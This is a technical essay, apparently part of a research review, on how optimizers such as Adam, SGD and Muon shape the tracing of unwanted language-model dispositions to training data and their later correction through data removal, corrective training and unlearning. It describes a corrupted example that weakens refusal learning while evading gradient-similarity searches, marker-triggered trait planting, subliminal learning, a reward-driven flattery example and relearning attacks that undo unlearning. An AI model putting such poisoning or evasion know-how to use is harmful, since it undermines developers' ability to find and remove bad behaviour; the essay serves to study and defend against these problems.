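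Of these scores, only the adapted version of LESS contains anything from Adam. The theory in earlier sections predicts several kinds of error in the others.

Texts with large gradients may rank too high, as the paraphrase experiment suggested. A text's gradient is usually a sum over its tokens, so a text ten times as long can have a gradient up to ten times as large, or about three times as large if the tokens' gradients point in unrelated directions. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) corrects for large gradients with a method called TrackStar, which was used to trace facts in a model with eight billion parameters to its 365 million pretraining passages. TrackStar divides each gradient by the square root of the second moment from Adafactor, an optimizer related to Adam, so that a few parameters with unusually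 large gradients don't dominate the score. It then scales every gradient to length 1, because otherwise the same high-gradient passages tend to rank at the top for many different queries. Chang and colleagues found these corrections critical at that scale.

This is good evidence that raw gradient scores overrate such texts, but weaker evidence that Adam is the reason. TrackStar divides both the training gradient and the query's gradient by $\sqrt v$, so their product contains $1/v$, whereas an Adam step would give $1/\sqrt v$. Chang and colleagues note that this division is equivalent to a simple correction for curvature. Adam has no counterpart to scaling gradients to length 1, because within a batch, a text whose gradient is ten times as large still adds ten times as much to the first moment.

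The preconditioner can change a ranking even when no text is unusually long. Suppose a query has the gradient $(1, 1)$ and two texts have the gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.02)$. A plain dot product gives the texts scores of 1 and 0.02. If $\sqrt v$ is 1 for the first parameter and 0.01 for the second, dividing by $\sqrt v$, as Adam does, changes the scores to 1 and 2 and reverses the order. Reddy and colleagues leave out the curvature correction because they need only a ranking, but such corrections can affect rankings too.

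When explaining a particular training run, it matters when each example was seen. In Paulo and colleagues' training, the learning rate rose for 10 steps and then fell steadily to zero by about step 369. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a gradient that arrived 20 steps before the end would have moved the parameters only about a fourteenth as far as the same gradient halfway through, leaving aside curvature and changes in $v$. This is partly because the learning rate was lower and partly because training stopped before the first moment had applied the gradient's full contribution. A score computed at the last checkpoint doesn't account for this difference, so it overrates the late example. This isn't a problem when predicting the effect of retraining in a new random order.

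The hardest examples to find are those that affected a behaviour only through $v$. None of these studies considers such a case, but the earlier spike calculation gives one. Suppose a model is learning to refuse harmful requests, and every refusal example has the gradient $(0.01, 0.01)$. A corrupted text then arrives with the gradient $(1, -1)$. Its squared gradients raise $v$ on both parameters, so later refusal examples move the model much less than they otherwise would. The corrupted text would be largely responsible for a model that complies too readily. A search by gradient similarity would still give it a score of zero, because a query about refusal has the gradient $(1, 1)$, whose dot product with $(1, -1)$ is zero. Dividing by $\sqrt v$ leaves the score at zero because $v$ is the same for both parameters. AdamW-influence, by contrast, does track an example's effect through $v$.

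It is unknown how often such errors occur for real dispositions. None of these studies trained the same model on the same data with two optimizers and traced the same disposition in both. *OptiSelect* notes that earlier work on optimizer-aware influence had not compared the scores that different optimizers produce, and its own comparison concerns useful data, not unwanted behaviour. The claim that the optimizer changes which examples are responsible for a disposition is therefore inferred from theory, replays of short runs and experiments on rare examples. A direct test could use Paulo and colleagues' correlations between seeds as a baseline. If scores from an Adam run and a Muon run also correlated at about 0.8, changing the optimizer would affect the scores no more than changing the seed.

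### What a faithful trace requires

To follow an example through an Adam run, one needs the learning rate, the contents of the batch, the parameters and both moments at every step. The learning rate and batch contents take almost no space. The parameters and moments together take 12 bytes per parameter at 32-bit precision, or 84 gigabytes per step for a model with seven billion parameters. Saving them at each of 369 steps would take about 31 terabytes. A LoRA run that trains 80 million parameters would need only about 350 gigabytes for the same number of steps, so complete records are practical for small fine-tuning runs. For larger runs, a developer can save occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them, provided that the software reproduces the run exactly.

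*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that makes the gradient part of this easier by recording per-example gradients while an existing training program runs. The library requires no changes to the training loop and works with the software used to train OLMo. Like Ding and colleagues' method, it can use a layer's inputs and error signals in place of the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and a text of 512 tokens, storing these takes a quarter of the space.

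The library also includes AdamW-influence and can convert a gradient into an Adam step using the optimizer's current moments. To do the conversion, it substitutes the example's gradient for the batch gradient in both $m$ and $v$. The size of a very large gradient then largely cancels out, as in Kingma and Ba's case of a rare gradient, so a single outlier cannot dominate the score. However, this treats the example as if it were the whole batch, which overstates its effect on $v$.

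In speed tests, the library handled models with up to 110 billion parameters on four H200 processors and was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. Each test scored 512 sequences of 512 tokens, about 260,000 tokens in all, with methods that do not follow an example's effect through later training steps. The tests show that gradients of very large models can be computed, but tracing a complete training run at that size would take far more work. Methods that need less computation have already scored whole data sets. Reddy and colleagues processed their 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors, and Xiao and Aranguri needed 128 processor-hours for LESS and about 12 for the probe.

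Matching Adam's preconditioner need not add much computation. If $v$ stays fixed, dividing the query's gradient by $\sqrt v$ gives the same dot products as dividing every training gradient, and there are far fewer queries than training examples. However, $v$ itself is difficult to obtain.

Outsiders can do some of this with open releases. The OLMo 2 release includes checkpoints from between the post-training stages, and its preference data are public, so Goodfire could repeat DPO from the right starting point. But model weights do not include the optimizer's moments. An outsider who has the weights, the data and the batch size can estimate $v$ by running several hundred batches through a checkpoint and averaging the squared batch gradients. Squaring single-example gradients instead could overestimate $v$ by a factor of up to the batch size. The estimate recovers the typical size of $v$, which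 is enough to correct the preconditioner, but it misses any spikes in the original run. Finding an example like the corrupted text above would therefore require the saved moments or enough detail to reproduce the run.

### When the model produces its own training data

Even a perfect record of a training run is not enough to trace a disposition to its source if the model helped create its training data. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own responses and the rewards they receive, so one early response can change what the model later writes and trains on. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two counterfactuals. Replay cancels the update from one response and keeps all later data as they were. Intervention cancels the same update and lets the altered model generate new data from then on.

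Rege's simplest setting, in which a learner chooses between two options in each of two rounds, shows the difference. Here the options are a flattering reply, which always earns a reward of 1, and an honest one, which earns 0. The model starts out flattering with probability 0.5, and each rewarded reply raises the log-odds of flattery by 0.5 divided by the current probability of flattery. The model flatters in the first round, which raises the probability to 0.73. A second flattering reply would raise it to 0.84, while an honest reply would leave it unchanged.

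In replay, cancelling the first update lowers the final probability of flattery by 0.144, averaged over the second replies that the original model might have given. But without the first update, the model would flatter in the second round only 50% of the time, not 73%, and so would earn fewer rewards for flattery. When it writes its own second reply, the final probability falls by 0.198 on average, from 0.813 to 0.616. Replay misses about a quarter of the effect, and this gap can grow over the many more rounds of a longer run. Rege also constructs a case in which the effects measured by replay and intervention have opposite signs.

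More replays cannot always close the gap. Rege proves that knowing the outcome of replaying every possible sequence of later data, and how likely each sequence was in the original run, is not always enough to work out the effect of intervention. One can work it out if the learner affects its future data only through choices whose probabilities are known, and if the original learner had some chance of producing any data the altered learner might. In that case, one can reweight the recorded data by how much more or less likely the altered learner would have been to produce them.

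Language models record the probability of every token they write, so the exception may apply when prompts and rewards come from a fixed source. But the weights become unmanageable for long responses. If the altered model is just 1% more likely to write each of 1,000 tokens, the response gets a weight of about 21,000, and a handful of responses would dominate the estimate. Most existing methods for reinforcement learning avoid this problem by keeping later data fixed or by estimating effects only a short way ahead.

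The optimizer has a larger role in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own responses, than in training on fixed data. It determines how far a rewarded response moves the parameters, and therefore what the model writes next. If two runs start from the same model and use the same prompts, but one uses SGD and the other Adam, they will soon be training on different responses. Many of the examples responsible for a disposition in one run may never have been generated in the other.

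## Correcting an unwanted disposition once its data have been found

A developer who has traced a disposition to part of the training data can remove that part and retrain, or correct the existing model. They can correct it by training it further on examples of better behaviour, or by unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge or behaviour. The optimizer affects the result in each case.

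### Removing a group of examples

Attribution methods usually score one example at a time, but developers remove examples in groups. The standard estimate of a group's effect is the sum of its members' scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, compared these sums with the actual effects of removing many kinds of group. The sums correlated well with the actual effects but could differ greatly from them in size. They showed theoretically that the correlation need not hold in general.

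Adding up the effects of separate deletions can underestimate or overestimate the effect of making them together. In the earlier case of two identical examples, the sum is too small, because deleting either copy changed nothing but deleting both would leave the parameter at 0 and the loss at 0.5. The sum is too large when a behaviour appears only if two different sets of examples are both present. Deleting either set then removes all of the behaviour, so adding the two effects counts it twice.

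Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for pairs of examples. Let $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta, z_i)$, which is $n$ times the parameter shift that the influence function predicts from deleting $z_i$. For a group $S$ and a query loss $f$ with Hessian $H_f$, their estimate of the change in $f$ is

$$\frac1n\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)\cdot\sum_{i\in S}u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}u_i^\top H_f\,u_j.$$

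The first term is the usual sum. Where $f$ curves upwards, the second term is positive for pairs of examples that shift the parameters in similar directions. Heo and colleagues tested six combinations of small models and data sets, removing groups of similar examples and retraining each time. Their estimate ranked the groups better than the usual sum did in all six, raising the rank correlation by up to 0.67.

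They also used the two formulas to choose instruction data for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's average score on seven tasks was 66.9 with the pair term, which accounts for overlap between examples. Without that term, the average was 57.3, lower than the 63.0 for randomly chosen data.

The correction still depends on gradients at the trained model, which fits the two copies exactly, so it predicts no effect for them, as the plain influence function does. Another problem is that a total near zero can hide large effects that cancel, as Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One*. Their method splits a group into clusters and weights each cluster separately. They tested it only against Bae and colleagues' counterfactual, in which the model stays close to its present state, so the method's accuracy for full retraining is unknown.

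Neither formula includes the optimizer, and Adam adds another reason why the effect of a group of examples isn't the sum of their individual effects. Examples with large gradients raise the second moment $v$ and so shorten the steps that other examples produce, as the spike did earlier. Suppose ordinary examples alone would keep $v$ at 0.0001 on some parameter, and ten unusual examples that recur throughout training each add 0.00008. Then $v$ is 0.0009, and an ordinary gradient of 0.01 moves the parameter by a third of the learning rate instead of the full rate.

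Deleting the unusual examples removes their own updates and also lengthens the steps taken on ordinary examples. Deleting one of the ten lengthens each ordinary step by 0.016 learning rates, so adding up ten single deletions predicts an increase of 0.16. Deleting all ten together lengthens each step by 0.67, about four times as much. Under SGD, the ordinary steps would stay the same length. The longer steps help if the remaining examples teach good behaviour, but they also strengthen the effect of any milder examples of the unwanted disposition that the search missed.

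No published removal experiment appears to have tested this prediction. Ding and colleagues get additive scores under Adam by assuming that the optimizer state is fixed, which rules the effect out. Paulo and colleagues removed whole groups, but only under Adam. Replaying training twice without the group could isolate the effect, with one run letting $v$ change and the other using the values of $v$ from the original run.

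### When a combination of examples is responsible

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a case where a behaviour depends on two sets of examples together. They fine-tuned language models on data designed to instil a trait, such as answering in German or giving misaligned responses. In their main experiments, this data had little or no effect on its own. When they added clean data of a similar kind, the models learned the trait, but showed it mainly when a prompt contained a feature that had marked the trait data. A small image classifier behaved the same way.

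Clarke and colleagues hypothesize that the clean examples link the trait to the marking feature because they contain the task without the feature or the trait. The designed data always combines the feature with the same kind of task, so it does not show which of the two goes with the trait. They describe this with a simple regression model.

Leaving out either set of examples would largely prevent the behaviour, so neither set is responsible alone. A filter that judges each example separately could miss the problem, and so could a trial run on only the suspicious examples. A test that removes suspicious examples therefore has to keep the rest of the training data.

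The optimizer changed the outcome as well. When Clarke and colleagues replaced AdamW with SGD, the trait never appeared in one experiment, and in another it appeared whether or not the feature was present. Their regression model doesn't include the optimizer, so it can't explain this difference.

Studies disagree about whether SGD prevents subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that adaptive optimizers, such as Adam, are crucial for it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that in LoRA training, SGD with a well-tuned learning rate passes on the trait at least as strongly as AdamW. So if a model doesn't learn a trait under SGD, that is weak evidence of safety unless the experimenters tried a wide range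 of learning rates.

### The first steps of corrective training

Corrective training can start with a fresh optimizer state or continue with the old one. With a fresh state, Adam's bias correction makes the first step use the gradient divided by its own size, so each parameter moves by about one learning rate, however small its gradient. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) derives the same result for parameters that join training late. A warm-up period with a low learning rate limits these first steps.

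An inherited optimizer state can also delay the correction. Suppose the old data raised a parameter by one learning rate per step, and the corrective examples have equal and opposite gradients. With a fresh state, the parameter falls at once, but with the old state and $\beta_1 = 0.9$, it keeps rising for six more steps and takes about 14 steps in total to return to where it started. If the corrective gradients are only a tenth as large, the old $v$ also limits each step to about a tenth of the learning rate until $v$ decays.

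Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, observed this kind of delayed effect in small language models. Xu trained one copy of a model on data with a slight preference for owls and another on neutral data, then transferred the first moment from the owl copy to the neutral copy. The neutral copy's outputs did not change at first, but further training on neutral data gradually changed its parameters and internal activations. Transferring the parameters together with the first moment reproduced almost all of the later effect on behaviour.

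Later training determined whether the old data strengthened or weakened the preference. Across 42 ordinary continuations of eight steps each, the old data strengthened it in 29 and weakened it in 13. Removing harmful data partway through a run therefore does not end its influence, and a test immediately after the removal may not predict the final behaviour.

Adam's second moment can also affect how far a network shifts in response to new training. In *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026) trained small networks to reconstruct two signals, using two different training histories that gave nearly the same accuracy on each signal. They then gave both networks the same ten updates favouring the signal that earlier training had neglected. On a scale from −1 to 1, the networks' shifts towards that signal differed by 0.195 when they kept their Adam states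 from earlier training, but by only 0.010 when those states were reset. Swapping the second moments between the networks reversed which one shifted further.

By 500 updates, the two networks had reached similar relative accuracy. Two language models that score equally on a test of flattery might also respond differently to the first steps of the same correction, though nobody appears to have tested this.

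The initial optimizer state may not matter in longer runs. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) continued training a model with 405 million parameters on 40 billion tokens from a new data set and found no lasting difference between keeping and discarding the optimizer state. That study used $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which leaves less than 1% of the old second moment after 100 steps. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, 37% remains after 1,000 steps, so a short correction could end while the old gradients still strongly affect $v$.

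Resetting the optimizer has helped in some other settings. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) found that, for a reinforcement learning agent, resetting only the second moment helped considerably, resetting only the first did not, and resetting both worked best. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) found that a language model did better over 2,500 steps after a reset, but the reset run also had a new learning rate schedule, so the moments may not explain the improvement.

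### What corrective training makes a model forget

A good correction removes the disposition and leaves other abilities intact. Liu and colleagues found that models forget less when fine-tuning uses the same optimizer as pretraining. In their test of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model pretrained with AdamW, full fine-tuning with AdamW preserved more general ability than Muon or LoRA did for the same gain in mathematics.

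Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, agree that matching the optimizers used in pretraining and fine-tuning reduces forgetting, but find little practical benefit. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters, varying the share of AdamW and Muon updates in each stage. Matching reduced forgetting beyond the optimizers' separate effects. Its extra effect on benchmark scores ranged from −0.6 to +0.3 points, about as much as scores varied between seeds. A larger share of Muon updates in fine-tuning generally caused more forgetting, whatever the pretraining optimizer.

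*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports that, at the same fine-tuning loss, Muon-based methods caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in one small model and 2.1 times as much in another.

These studies measure forgetting by the loss on pretraining text or by general benchmarks, and none of them involves removing a disposition. If the disposition came from pretraining, an optimizer that better preserves what a model learned in pretraining might preserve the disposition too. To compare optimizers fairly, researchers would therefore need to train with each one until the disposition had weakened by the same amount, then measure the damage to other abilities.

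### Whether unlearning survives later training

Most unlearning methods minimize a forget loss, which falls as the model loses the unwanted material, plus a retain loss, which protects its other abilities. The unlearning is often easily reversed. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that briefly fine-tuning on a few dozen of the forgotten examples restored the knowledge.

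Fan and colleagues try to prevent this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the loss at the worst point within a distance $\rho$ of the current parameters. For the forget loss $\ell_f$, this is approximately

$$\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|.$$

The added term resembles gradient descent's implicit penalty on large gradients, but the developer chooses its strength and applies it only to the forget loss. Fan and colleagues report that, in tests on hazardous knowledge and copyrighted text, SAM and several other smoothing methods made unlearning more resistant to relearning.

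Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, kept the unlearning losses the same and changed the optimizer. They compared Sophia, which uses curvature, with Adam, with methods that use only the signs of updates, and with a zeroth-order method that calculates no gradients. The zeroth-order method measures the loss $f$ on either side of the current parameters along a random direction $u$, and estimates the gradient as

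$$\frac{f(\theta+\mu u)-f(\theta-\mu u)}{2\mu}\,u.$$

On average, this follows the gradient of a smoothed loss, which Lang and colleagues expect to lead to solutions that later changes disturb less.

After unlearning, the models were either stored at 4-bit precision or fine-tuned for 100 steps on forgotten text. At 4-bit precision, forgotten text returned most under Sophia, followed by Adam, and less under the sign-based methods. After fine-tuning, the sign-based methods were only occasionally better than Adam. Forgotten text returned least under the zeroth-order method in both tests, but that method had removed less to begin with and did the most damage to other knowledge. Some of its resistance could come from that damage, because a weaker model may relearn more slowly. Alternating between Adam and the zeroth-order method kept much of the resistance with less damage, and did better than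 SAM.

Lang and colleagues conclude that optimizers which use less information make unlearning more robust. In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) come close to the opposite conclusion, reporting that forgotten knowledge returns less under Muon, KLShampoo and SOAP, which, unlike AdamW, use the matrix structure of the weights. The table shows some of their scores before any relearning. Each score combines forgetting, privacy and usefulness. The models had to forget 5% or 10% of a set of invented facts, and models that had never seen those facts scored 0.72 to 0.74.

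| Unlearning loss, model size, share forgotten | AdamW | Sophia | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, 1B, 10% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Gradient difference, 3B, 10% | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Negative preference, 1B, 10% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Negative preference, 1B, 5% | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The optimizer made a large difference in two of these rows and almost none in the others. With a third loss, which changes the model's internal activations, AdamW scored slightly higher than Muon on the smaller model. The two studies may conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Muon discards the sizes of an update's singular values, much as a sign-based method discards the sizes of the update's entries. SOAP is harder to fit into Lang and colleagues' account because it keeps more detailed statistics than Adam.

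Other studies leave it unclear how much flatness contributes. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) measured how much accuracy an image classifier regained on forgotten images after one epoch of relearning. At the lowest relearning rate, with SGD as the base optimizer, a variant of SAM reduced the gain from 13.1 to 8.3 points for one unlearning method, but only from 8.6 to 8.5 for another. At the highest rate, it increased the second method's gain from 12.8 to 13.0. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) found that training with SAM made later unlearning more stable, but helped less than training long past the point where the model fits its data.

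*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the fragility to the fact that ordinary unlearning mainly changes the strongest components of the model's internal representations, which relearning restores within a few steps. Restoring a component of strength $\sigma$ takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so changes to weak components should last longer. This scaling is typical of gradient descent. Adam and Muon can learn weak features faster, as the experiments on rare examples showed, so these changes might be undone sooner if the later fine-tuning used one of them.

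Resistance to relearning may also be only temporary. *EvoMU* (2026) found that models recovered similar amounts of knowledge after enough fine-tuning, whichever of the tested unlearning methods had been used. Developers comparing optimizers should therefore measure how many steps recovery takes and repeat the test with the optimizers that later users are likely to choose.

### Testing a small removal first

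Before removing a large part of the data, a developer can test the ranking by retraining without a small group of high-scoring examples. The test should use the planned optimizer, batch size and learning rate schedule, and start from the same checkpoint and optimizer state as the full run. It also needs a comparison run that removes a random group of the same size. Both runs should have the same number of training steps, because a shorter run could look like a successful correction.

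The developer also needs to retrain enough times, both with and without the removed examples. Paulo and colleagues' best removal lowered the rate of misaligned answers by only about 5 percentage points. They collected 440 responses per model. If those responses were independent, sampling error would give the difference between two models a standard error of about 3.3 points, and differences between training seeds would add to that. Training twelve models with the examples and twelve without would reduce the 3.3 points to about 1.

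If removing the high-scoring group has no more effect than removing the random one, the ranking is a poor basis for a larger removal. If it has more effect, the developer can split the group in half and remove each half separately. If the two effects don't add up to the effect of removing the whole group, single-example scores are unreliable for deciding how much data to remove, and the developer should test larger groups directly.
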